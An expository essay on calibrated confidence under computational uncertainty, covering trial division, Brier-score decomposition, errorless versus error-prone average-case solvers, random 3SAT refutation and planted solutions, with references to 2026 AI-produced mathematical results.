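# Calibrated confidence when answers are too costly to check

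## Uncertainty that comes from limited computation

Computational uncertainty remains when a reasoner, whether a person or an AI system, has all the information needed to answer a question but too little time to work the answer out. Long calculations, unread proofs and large search problems all produce it. The answer is already fixed, but fully checking it may take more time or computation than anyone has. People who rely on the reasoner then often have only a stated probability to go on, and it is not obvious what that probability means.

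*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of two friends who see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One bets that the number is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers, and offers the other ten-to-one odds. Neither can factor a seven-digit number mentally.

Simple arithmetic can still give an estimate of the chance that the number is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in $\ln N$ whole numbers near a large number $N$ is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), which here gives a density of $1/\ln N \approx 0.063$. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance of a prime exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%, so someone who knew only the density would decline. But the number is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 37, which is not a multiple of 3. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 raises the density of primes among the remaining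 numbers by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4. The chance is then 0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 24%, so the bet now looks worth taking. (Kosoy rounds the density to 0.06 and gets 22%.)

With a pencil and a few more minutes, the friend could try the primes from 7 to 29. None of them divides the number, so the same correction, a factor of $p/(p-1)$ for each prime $p$, raises the probability to about 40%. Continuing through 269 would raise it past 60%. But the friend loses the bet, because the next prime, 271, divides the number (271 × 28099 = 7614829), and finding this reduces the probability to 0.

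An estimate of 24% was reasonable for someone who could test three primes, 40% for someone who could test ten, and 0 for someone who got as far as the fifty-eighth. For most of the way, extra work moved the estimate away from the truth, although nothing about the number was random. As Kosoy points out, the standard accounts of probability have trouble with probabilities between 0 and 1 in this case. If probability is a long-run frequency, there is no frequency to observe, because this one number is either prime or not. If it is a degree of belief, the classical theory assumes that doubt comes only from missing information, but the licence plate already contains all the information needed. Kosoy's formal theory instead treats a probability as an approximate solution that an algorithm reaches under a time limit.

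### The costs of finding, checking and ruling out

A computer factors 7614829 instantly, so the friends are uncertain only because of how little computation they can do. Computers have the same problem with larger numbers. Computational complexity theory studies how the work grows with the length $n$ of the input, and its main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, and exponential growth, such as $2^n$. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps. Recovering the factors from the product takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps with the number field sieve, a standard factoring method. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on factoring being so much slower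 than multiplying.

Finding an answer, checking a proposed answer, and confirming that no answer exists are separate tasks that may require different amounts of computation. The standard classes of yes-or-no problems are based on these distinctions.

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. "Is this number prime?" is one of them, although the fast test does not produce the factors of a composite number.
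- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a *witness*, a piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. "Can this Sudoku grid be completed?" is an example (for grids of any size), and the completed grid is the witness.
- **coNP** contains the problems in which every "no" has a witness. "Is this grid impossible to complete?" is an example. One completed grid refutes the claim, but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that would confirm it for every impossible grid.

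At the end of November 2026, it was still an open question whether P equals NP, meaning that anything easy to check is also easy to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. That belief is a case of computational uncertainty. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 97%. New proofs alone then changed his estimate. He lowered it to 95% after AI models refuted a related conjecture, then raised it to 96% after they proved an algebraic analogue.

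*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes a problem that involved all three difficulties. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether the numbers from 1 to $n$ can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. The paper turns this into a logical formula. Each number gets a true-or-false variable for its group, and each triple adds the condition that its three variables are not all equal. A division exists exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the whole formula.

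A division exists for $n$ = 7824, and a computer can check it in a second. None exists for $n$ = 7825, and proving this took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 more processor-hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a later check that used a formally verified program. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor-days and the final pass over its million cases took 2,608, so in that instance checking took about five times as much processor time as solving.

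Both $5180^2 + 5865^2$ and $625^2 + 7800^2$ equal $7825^2$. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one group and 625 and 7800 are in the other, so 7825 cannot join either. This explanation of the impossibility is short, but showing that it holds for every valid division takes all of the computation. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

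Recent progress has not reduced the computation such checks need in practice. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that deciding whether formulas of this general kind have a solution takes exponential time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm improves on trying every possibility only for formulas with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

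Proposed answers to some questions are much easier to check than others. A factorisation is easy to check. Anyone who doubts that 7614829 is composite can multiply 271 by 28099. When an answer is this easy to check, nobody needs to know how confident its author was.

Checking a long research proof takes experts months of reading, unless the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The certificate moves most of the checking to a machine. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) noted the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that only some of them had Lean certificates and that people appeared to have understood almost none of them. Even a proof with a certificate can take a long time to understand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million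 lines of Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct its ideas. He also observed that none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had. The comparison is rough, since easier results may also be easier to certify, but it suggests that errors get through when checking takes a lot of work.

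Finally, some claims have no known short check, such as the claim that a large formula has no solution. The proof in the 7825 case was enormous but still manageable. For other formulas of similar size, the shortest proof anyone can find may be far too long to write down.

Expert conviction is a poor substitute for checking an answer, even when checking takes a lot of work or no short check is known. The matrix multiplication exponent ω measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers has to grow as the tables get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" over decades that ω is 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. This one error does not show that experts are overconfident in general, because judging that requires many questions and a way to score the confidence attached to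 the answers.

### Calibration and resolution

A confidence report is the probability that a system states for its own answer being correct. At a minimum, such reports should be *calibrated*, meaning that a fraction $p$ of the answers given confidence $p$ are correct. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define calibration the same way for forecasts of any yes-or-no event. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Someone with no other information does best by treating a calibrated 24% as a true 24%, for instance when deciding whether to take a bet.

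Calibration alone is a weak requirement, as the licence plates show. Suppose the friends see 1,000 plates, all with numbers near 7.6 million that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 240 of the numbers are prime. A forecaster who says "24%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which numbers are prime. A second forecaster also checks whether each number is divisible by any prime from 7 to 29. This rules out about 400 numbers, which get a probability of 0. The other 600 get 40%, and since 240 of them are prime, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated too. Someone looking for primes who had time to fully test only 100 numbers would find about 24 using the first forecaster's probabilities, the same as by picking at random, and about 40 using the second's.

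What the second forecaster has and the first lacks is *resolution*, the extent to which the probabilities separate the true cases from the false ones. (Some authors call it discrimination, as in *Calibration in Context* (2026).) One score captures both qualities. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is $p$ but reports $q$ expects a score of

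$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. A score with this property, which rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually believe, is a *proper scoring rule*.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts. To compute them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let $w_i$ be the share of all forecasts that fall in group $i$, $\hat p_i$ the probability stated there, $p_i$ the fraction of that group that turned out true, and $\bar p$ the fraction true overall (the base rate). In the form that appears in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019),

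$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\hat p_i-p_i)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. For the plates it is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.182, which is also the score of the forecaster who always reports the base rate. The table adds two more forecasters. One does the same divisions as the second forecaster but reports 70% where 40% is right, and the other factors every number.

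| Forecaster | Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 24% for all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Divides by 7 to 29 | 0% for 400, 40% for 600 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.144 |
| Same divisions, overconfident | 0% for 400, 70% for 600 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.198 |
| Factors every number | 0% for 760, 100% for 240 | 0 | 0.182 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster knows more than the base-rate forecaster but scores worse, because their calibration error exceeds their resolution. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), the test of a useful forecast is whether its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

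Any weather forecaster who has only today's observations would still make some error, however much computing power was available. With the plates, more division alone would lower the score from 0.144 to 0. The score alone isn't enough to tell which situation a forecaster is in. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error can mean that the world is random, or that it is deterministic but complex enough to look random to the predictors under consideration.

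### Calibrated over which questions

All these figures are averages over the 1,000 plates, and they depend on where the plates come from. The estimate of 24% is right if the issuing office hands out numbers evenly. The same arithmetic would give badly miscalibrated estimates for the numbers inside many encryption keys, which software makes by multiplying two large primes. No small prime divides such a number, so trial division would keep raising the estimated chance that it is prime, even though every one of these numbers is composite.

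A claim of calibration therefore has to name a population of questions. The standard way to do this in complexity theory is with a *distributional problem*, which Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) define in *Average-Case Complexity* as a pair $(L, \mathcal{D})$. $L$ is the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes", and $\mathcal{D}$ gives a probability distribution over inputs for each input size $n$. For the licence plates, $L$ is the set of primes and $\mathcal{D}$ picks each $n$-digit number with equal probability. For a harder example, let $L$ be the set of formulas that have no solution and let $\mathcal{D}$ build formulas from randomly drawn clauses. The difficulty of that problem appears to depend heavily on how many clauses $\mathcal{D}$ draws.

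Leonid Levin laid the foundations of this theory in the 1980s, in part to find out when algorithms that give a wrong answer or output "don't know" on some inputs can still do well on typical ones. He also proved that for at least one distribution of inputs, doing well on average is as hard as doing well on every input. Bogdanov and Trevisan therefore work mainly with *samplable* distributions, those from which an efficient program can draw examples. Arguably, any distribution that occurs in nature is samplable.

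## Solvers that abstain and solvers that guess

An algorithm that cannot solve every input in the time it has can fail by outputting "don't know", which complexity theorists write as ⊥, or by outputting a wrong answer. Someone who receives ⊥ knows that the algorithm failed on that question, whereas a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Average-case complexity theory therefore has two definitions of doing well on typical inputs, one that allows only ⊥ as a failure and one that allows wrong answers.

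### The two definitions

Both definitions apply to a distributional problem $(L, \mathcal{D})$. Here $L(x)$ is the right answer on input $x$, and $D_n$ is the distribution over inputs of size $n$. The user chooses a failure rate δ, and the algorithm may take longer when δ is smaller.

As Bogdanov and Trevisan define it, an *errorless heuristic scheme* is an algorithm $A$ that, for some polynomial $p$, meets three conditions for every size $n$ and every δ > 0:

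- On every input $x$ that $D_n$ can produce, $A$ outputs either $L(x)$ or ⊥.
- On every such input, $A$ runs for at most $p(n/\delta)$ steps.
- When $x$ comes from $D_n$, the probability that $A$ outputs ⊥ is at most δ.

The class AvgP contains the distributional problems that have such a scheme. An *error-prone heuristic scheme* has the same time limit, but a single condition replaces the other two:

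$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[A(x; n, \delta) \neq L(x)] \le \delta.$$

The class HeurP contains the problems that have a scheme of this type. (The word "error-prone" follows Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*; Bogdanov and Trevisan just say "heuristic".)

An errorless scheme must be right about every input it answers, and the distribution over inputs affects only how often it outputs ⊥. An error-prone scheme is guaranteed to be correct only on average over that distribution.

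### "Don't know" as a stopped clock

Hirahara and Santhanam write that an algorithm which never errs but sometimes abstains "efficiently recognizes when it is unable to solve" an input. It can do this without self-knowledge, by running a clock and outputting ⊥ when time runs out. Levin's original definition of average-case efficiency does not mention ⊥. It describes an algorithm that always answers correctly but occasionally takes a very long time, and the difficulty is defining "occasionally".

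The obvious measure of efficiency, average running time, depends too much on the choice of machine. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of an algorithm that takes about $n^2$ steps on all inputs of $n$ bits except for $2^{n/2}$ of them, where it takes $2^{n/2}$ steps. The slow inputs make up a fraction $2^{-n/2}$ of the total, so they add only about one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, each slow input takes $2^n$ steps and the average rises to about $2^{n/2}$, so the algorithm no longer counts as efficient. The median running time is more stable but too lenient, since an algorithm could take exponential time on a third of all inputs and still have a fast median.

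Levin's solution was to require that longer running times be correspondingly rarer. Let $t_A(x)$ be the number of steps that $A$ takes on $x$. Then $A$ runs in *average polynomial time* if there are a constant ε > 0 and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $n$ and every $T$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[t_A(x) \ge T] \le \frac{p(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Levin's equivalent form of the condition requires the average of $t_A(x)^{\varepsilon}$ to grow at most linearly in $n$. If switching machines squares every running time, the condition still holds, because halving $\varepsilon$ cancels the squaring.

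Any algorithm that meets this condition becomes an errorless scheme if it is stopped after $(p(n)/\delta)^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps and outputs ⊥ when it has not finished. By the inequality, the chance that it has not finished is at most δ. If $p(n) = n$ and ε = 1/2, then for inputs of size 100, a failure rate of 1% takes $(100/0.01)^2 = 10^8$ steps, and a failure rate of 0.1% takes $10^{10}$. Conversely, an errorless scheme becomes an algorithm that meets the condition if it is run with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it outputs something other than ⊥. At most one input in $2^k$ is still unanswered after $k$ rounds, so long runs are as rare as Levin requires.

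A problem has an errorless scheme exactly when some always-correct algorithm solves it in average polynomial time. If that algorithm is run with a time limit, an output of ⊥ means only that it did not finish in time.

### Replacing ⊥ with a guess

Replacing each ⊥ with an arbitrary answer turns any errorless scheme into an error-prone one. The new algorithm can be wrong only where the old one output ⊥, so its error rate is at most δ, and every problem in AvgP is also in HeurP. The next section covers the much harder question of whether a solver that guesses can be turned into one that abstains.

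Replacing each ⊥ with a coin flip destroys information. Suppose an errorless solver answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs ⊥ on the other 100. If coin flips replace the ⊥s, the solver gets about 950 right, but a user can no longer tell which 100 answers are coin flips. The best calibrated report is then 95% for every answer, which has a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. A user who could still see the ⊥s would report 100% for the 900 answers and 50% for each coin flip, and would score 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025.

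Algorithms that use random numbers need a looser form of the errorless definition. The version in Hirahara and Santhanam permits a wrong answer on any given input with probability at most δ, taken only over the algorithm's own coin flips. Running the algorithm several times can make such errors very rare, but it does not help when the algorithm fails because of the input itself. According to the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 11* (2023), there is no general way to raise the fraction of inputs on which an efficient algorithm succeeds.

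Solvers that abstain and solvers that guess also face the same limit on how rare their failures can become. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, consider problems that are at least as hard as everything in NP. If a polynomial-time algorithm for one of these problems is wrong on at most polynomially many inputs of each length, or is never wrong but outputs ⊥ on at most that many, then P equals NP. Since there are $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, a polynomial number of failures is a tiny fraction, and the result does not rule out failure rates low enough for almost any practical purpose.

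An AI model that guesses corresponds to an error-prone solver, but one that abstains corresponds to an errorless solver only if it is never wrong when it does answer. A program that releases a model's proof only if Lean accepts it, and otherwise outputs "don't know", is errorless in the formal sense (assuming that the formal statement matches the question). A model that declines questions when its confidence is too low is not errorless, because the answers it does give can still be wrong.

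The translation is also incomplete for solvers that guess, because the error-prone definition does not require them to report their confidence. Its δ applies to the whole population of questions, so an algorithm with a δ of 1% might have a small chance of error on every input or might always fail on one recognisable type of input.

### A guess that needs no work

A solver that guesses can be right on almost every input without doing any work. In *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, Goldreich gives the example of colouring the points of a random graph with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Almost no large random graph has such a colouring, so an algorithm that always answers "no" has an exponentially small error rate. Goldreich accepts this algorithm as a solution and prefers the definition that permits errors, arguing that anyone willing to ignore rare inputs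 should ignore them altogether, rather than allow a slow answer on them but still require a correct one.

That makes sense for a theory of which problems are typically hard. It is less helpful to someone with one particular graph, who would get the same "no" for any other graph. In this case, real evidence is easy to find. Four points that all link to one another need four colours, and a random graph with 100 points, in which each pair has an even chance of a link, contains about 61,000 such groups on average. An algorithm can search for one of these groups and output "no" if it finds one and ⊥ otherwise. This algorithm is never wrong, and it almost never abstains on such random graphs.

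With random logical formulas, the evidence can take far more computation to obtain. In the problem 3SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", for example "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In a random formula, each clause uses three different variables chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability 1/2.

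Take a random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses. Any given assignment makes a clause false only if all three literals are false, which has probability 1/8. So it makes all 1,000 clauses true with probability $(7/8)^{1000}$. There are $2^{100}$ assignments, and the probability that at least one of them works is no higher than the average number that work:

$$2^{100}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1000} = \left(2\cdot\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10}\right)^{100} \approx 0.526^{100} \approx 10^{-28}.$$

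Anyone who knows how the formula was generated can therefore answer "unsatisfiable" with confidence $1 - 10^{-28}$ without reading any of its clauses. That confidence is entirely justified, but it depends only on how the formula was generated, so it would be the same for every formula generated that way. Of the about $10^{6112}$ possible lists of 1,000 clauses, at least $10^{6053}$ are satisfiable, and the guess is wrong for every satisfiable one.

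An errorless solver cannot rely on satisfiable formulas being rare. Yu (2026), in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, notes that a refutation algorithm is not allowed to "cheat" by always outputting "unsatisfiable", because a few of the formulas have solutions. To give that answer, the solver has to *refute* the formula, which means showing that all $2^{100}$ assignments fail.

This is still easy for 100 variables, because a modern solver rules out huge numbers of assignments at once and finishes in well under a second. With 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, the chance that a solution exists drops to about $10^{-2789}$, so guessing that there is none is safer than before. But nobody knows a practical way to prove that a typical formula of that size has no solution.

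The guess also gives an error-prone scheme. If the user asks for a δ above the guess's own error rate, the scheme outputs "unsatisfiable". If δ is smaller, $1/\delta$ is exponentially large, so the time limit of $p(n/\delta)$ is long enough to try every assignment. Random 3SAT with ten clauses per variable is therefore in HeurP. Whether it is in AvgP is a famous open question.

### How many clauses a refutation needs

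Extra clauses make a formula easier to refute because contradictions then appear among fewer variables. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a simple method that works when the number of clauses is a large enough multiple of $n^2$. The method first sets one variable to true. Every clause that contains the variable's negation loses a literal, which leaves a set of two-literal clauses. Such formulas are easy to decide, and with enough clauses this one will almost certainly be contradictory. The method then repeats the process with the same variable set to false. If both cases are contradictory, the original formula has no solution. With 100 variables and 10,000 clauses, each case leaves about 150 two-literal clauses, which is usually enough for a contradiction. With only 1,000 clauses, each case leaves about 15, which are almost always satisfiable, so the method fails.

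Better methods turn the formula into a graph in which any solution would appear as a large set of points with no links between them. A computer can quickly calculate the graph's eigenvalues, which can prove that no such set exists. Later work reduced the number of clauses needed to about $n^{3/2}$. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed in 2006 that above about $n^{7/5}$ clauses, most formulas have a short refutation that a computer can check quickly, but they gave no efficient way to find it.

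The table ignores constant factors, so the figures for 10,000 variables are only rough.

| Number of clauses | For $n$ = 10,000 | Typical formula | What efficient algorithms can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5$n$ | Below 35,000 | Satisfiable | They find a solution |
| 4.26$n$ to $n^{7/5}$ | 42,600 to 398,000 | Unsatisfiable | No known method of refutation |
| $n^{7/5}$ to $n^{3/2}$ | 398,000 to 1 million | Unsatisfiable | They can check a short refutation, but not find one by any known method |
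| Above $n^{3/2}$ | Above 1 million | Unsatisfiable | They refute it using eigenvalues |
| Above $n^2$ | Above 100 million | Unsatisfiable | They refute it by fixing one variable |

Experiments put the switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Guessing is easy everywhere except close to that point, whereas refutation stays out of reach until there are far more clauses. (The formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses has exactly $n^{3/2}$ clauses, but that means little at so small a size.)

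In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed that this gap exists. *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025) states his hypothesis as follows. No polynomial-time algorithm can prove most random formulas unsatisfiable when the number of clauses per variable is constant, however large the constant. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, state a more cautious version, in which the algorithm must prove that every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. This task is harder, so it is safer to suppose that no efficient algorithm can do it. If the first version is right, random 3SAT with ten clauses per variable is in HeurP but not in AvgP, meaning that an efficient algorithm can guess correctly on almost every formula even though no efficient errorless scheme exists.

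A proof of Feige's hypothesis would also prove that P and NP differ, so the evidence for it is indirect and consists mainly of results showing that particular methods fail. Refutations in *resolution*, a simple proof system that covers ordinary case-by-case search, need exponential size when the number of clauses per variable is constant. Yu also cites matching limits for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a much stronger family of methods. These results don't rule out a new kind of algorithm that succeeds. The blog post *Truth vs Proof* (2012) reported no consensus on whether the hypothesis was true, in contrast to the broad agreement that P and NP differ.

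In October 2026, Chan and Xu found a polynomial-time algorithm that disproves the quantum counterpart of the hypothesis, in which each clause forbids a random direction in a continuous space instead of one of eight true-or-false patterns. The algorithm uses pairs of clauses that share one variable and conflict in a way that classical clauses cannot, so it does not carry over to ordinary 3SAT. There, Chan and Xu still put the number of clauses needed for efficient refutation of this stronger kind at about $n^{3/2}$. Even so, their result is a reason not to trust the hypothesis just because it looks natural.

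The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has limited relevance here. OpenAI's algorithm and the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) are correct on every formula, but neither provides an errorless scheme because their guaranteed running times, though less than exponential, are well above polynomial. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, also find that OpenAI's proof guarantees no speed-up for random formulas of any practical size.

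### "Don't know" and low confidence

Suppose that an errorless solver runs out of time on the formula with 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses and outputs ⊥. Anyone who knows where the formula came from should still be almost certain that it has no solution, rather than read ⊥ as a 50% chance of one. A system that abstains only when its confidence is below 90%, or even 99.9999%, would answer "unsatisfiable" and would almost certainly be right.

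Confidence can also be low on problems that are easy to solve. Near the switching point, about half of all random formulas with 100 variables and 430 clauses have solutions. Someone who knows only how the formulas were generated is about 50% confident that a given one has a solution, and might well abstain. Their confidence is low because they have done little work on the formula, which an ordinary solver settles in a fraction of a second.

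The two kinds of "don't know" therefore call for different responses. A time-out means that this algorithm failed within this budget, and the obvious remedy is more time or a better algorithm. The user should keep their earlier probability, perhaps adjusted because some kinds of input are more likely to cause a time-out. An abstention for low confidence gives the user information about the probability itself, and how useful that information is depends on whether the system's confidence is calibrated.

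High confidence without a certificate is also possible for claims that something exists. The Ottawa lecture discusses cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that all link to one another. A random graph with a million points almost certainly has a clique of 30, so "yes" is a safe answer to whether one exists. The clique itself would be a short, conclusive certificate, but no known efficient algorithm reliably finds one of that size. A simple search that adds one point at a time typically stops at about 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million.

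For cliques of more than about 40 points, the safe guess changes to "no", but it is again hard to prove. The lecture's method uses the eigenvalues of the graph and works only for sizes above $10\sqrt{n}$, which is 10,000 points here. For a clique of 100 points, "no" is almost certainly correct, but no known efficient method can prove it.

### Planted solutions

The two kinds of solver differ most clearly when the source of the questions changes. Suppose someone generates 1,000 random formulas, each with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, then secretly replaces 10 of them with formulas that have a solution. They *plant* each solution by choosing an assignment first and discarding every random clause that the assignment makes false.

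The guesser still answers "unsatisfiable" 1,000 times with a confidence of $1 - 10^{-28}$, and is wrong 10 times, an actual error rate of 1%. If half of the formulas have planted solutions, the guesser gives the same answers with the same stated confidence but is right only half the time. The same problem arises with the encryption keys in the previous section, which trial division makes look more and more like primes.

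An errorless solver never calls a planted formula unsatisfiable. It either finds a solution or outputs ⊥. If it answers 95% of purely random formulas within its time limit, abstaining on all 10 planted ones lowers its coverage only to about 94%. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) makes the same distinction between correctness and coverage in a survey of refutation methods. A refutation is valid for whatever formula it applies to, and the random model determines only how often one exists or how often an algorithm finds it. An errorless solver can still be useless, because it might output ⊥ every time on a sufficiently different population.

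Goldreich doubts that uniformly random inputs are relevant to most real applications, so what happens on other distributions matters in practice. Always guessing the same answer does well only if the other answer is very rare. In the distributions for which Goldreich considers three-colouring typically hard, both answers are fairly common.

A more careful guesser could examine the formula, because the simple method of planting leaves traces. It removes one of the eight possible patterns of true and false in a clause, the one in which all three literals are false. Each literal then agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. If a variable appears 30 times, about 17 of its literals agree, and over 100 variables this imbalance is enough to expose most of the planted formulas.

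Someone who wants to fool the guesser can plant a solution that is harder to detect. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a theorem of Feige's about an efficient test that nearly all random formulas pass if there are enough clauses per variable. A satisfiable formula can pass it too, but only if every solution makes exactly one literal true in about three quarters of the clauses, all three true in about one quarter, and two true in almost none. In that pattern, any two literals in a clause behave like two independent coin flips, so counting single literals or pairs does not distinguish the formula from a random one. Chan and Xu attribute the $n^{3/2}$ requirement of the standard refutation methods to this same property of 3SAT clauses.

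If the pattern held exactly, every clause would have an odd number of true literals. The hidden assignment would then be the solution to a set of linear equations, which a computer could solve quickly. Adding a small share of clauses with two true literals defeats that method.

Feige's hypothesis concerns solvers that must never call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so it does not rule out an efficient test that recognises one style of planting but misses others. A guesser that adds such tests can become more accurate on the kinds of planting they are designed to recognise. However, its stated confidence is meaningless against someone who knows which tests it uses and can find a satisfiable formula that passes them all.

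## When a solver can recognise its own errors

A fast solver that is right on 99% of its questions would be more useful if it could output "don't know" on the other 1%. In a 1995 survey, Russell Impagliazzo asked whether it is always possible, for problems in NP, to convert the first kind of solver into the second, and the question appears to still be open. The conversion is easy when someone can check each answer, for example because it comes with a witness.

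### Checking a proposed witness

In a *search problem*, the solver must produce a witness instead of only reporting whether one exists. For a logical formula, the witness is a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check by going through the clauses once. A short program can return the assignments that satisfy the formula and replace all other output with ⊥. The user then never receives a wrong assignment, however unreliable the solver is.

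Checking can make even a very poor solver useful. The University of Ottawa lecture gives the example of discrete logarithms. Modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11), the powers of 2 run through all the numbers from 1 to 10 and then repeat. The task is to find the exponent that produces a given number. In practice, the modulus has hundreds of digits and the task is hard.

Suppose a solver succeeds on only 1% of the possible inputs, and a user wants the exponent that turns 2 into 9 modulo 11. The user picks a random exponent, say 7, and multiplies 9 by $2^7$, which gives 8 modulo 11. If the solver finds that 8 is $2^3$, the user subtracts 7 from 3 to get −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers repeat every ten steps. The user can check this answer by confirming that $2^6 = 64$ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. Because the exponent is random, the multiplied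 number is equally likely to be any of the powers, whatever the original input was, so each attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, the user has the right exponent with a probability above 99%.

Every input in that example has an exponent to find, but a formula may have no solution. If a search fails, either the formula has no solution or the solver missed one. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 formulas have solutions and that the solver finds 495 of them. Those 495 answers are certain. Of the other 505 formulas, 500 have no solution, so the solver should answer "no" with about 99% confidence. Answering ⊥ for all 505 would remove every error but reduce coverage to 49.5%.

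### From yes-or-no answers to witnesses

The error-prone solvers in the previous section output only "yes" or "no", so a user who wants to check a "yes" has to extract a witness from them. If a solver is always right, the user can do this by asking whether the formula has a solution in which the first variable is true, fixing that variable to match the answer, and repeating for each remaining variable. For 100 variables, this takes 100 questions.

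The procedure can fail completely with a solver that is only right on average. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues explain in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity* (1989) that the later questions may be too rare to matter to the solver's error rate. A question that fixes the first 50 bits of a 100-bit witness is about $2^{50}$ times less probable than the original input, if all 50-bit beginnings are equally likely. So a solver could be wrong on every question that leads to a real witness and still have a tiny error rate.

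Their condition for avoiding this is called *domination*. Let μ be the distribution of the original inputs and μ′ the distribution on which the solver does well. Let Ask$(x, q)$ be the probability that the procedure asks question $q$ when the input is $x$. Then some constant $c$ must satisfy, for every question $q$,

$$\mu'(q) \ge \frac{1}{|q|^{c}} \sum_x \text{Ask}(x, q)\,\mu(x).$$

A question that comes up often in the procedure is therefore also reasonably common under μ′, so the solver's error rate can grow by at most a polynomial factor.

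When each input has at most one witness, the user can instead meet the condition by asking, for each position $i$, whether bit $i$ of the witness is 1. Each of these questions is less likely than the original input only by a factor equal to the number of bits. If the witness has 100 bits and the solver is wrong on one question in 10,000, at most 1% of inputs lead to any wrong bit.

Inputs with several witnesses need another step. If the solutions of a two-variable formula are 01 and 10, the solver correctly reports for each position that some solution has a 1 there, but combining these answers gives 11, which is not a solution. Ben-David and colleagues use Valiant and Vazirani's method of adding random conditions until about one solution is left. Each condition requires a random subset of the bits to have an even sum, or an odd one, and removes about half of the solutions. Ten conditions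 reduce 1,000 solutions to about one. The number of solutions is unknown, so the procedure tries every possible number of conditions and tests each resulting candidate.

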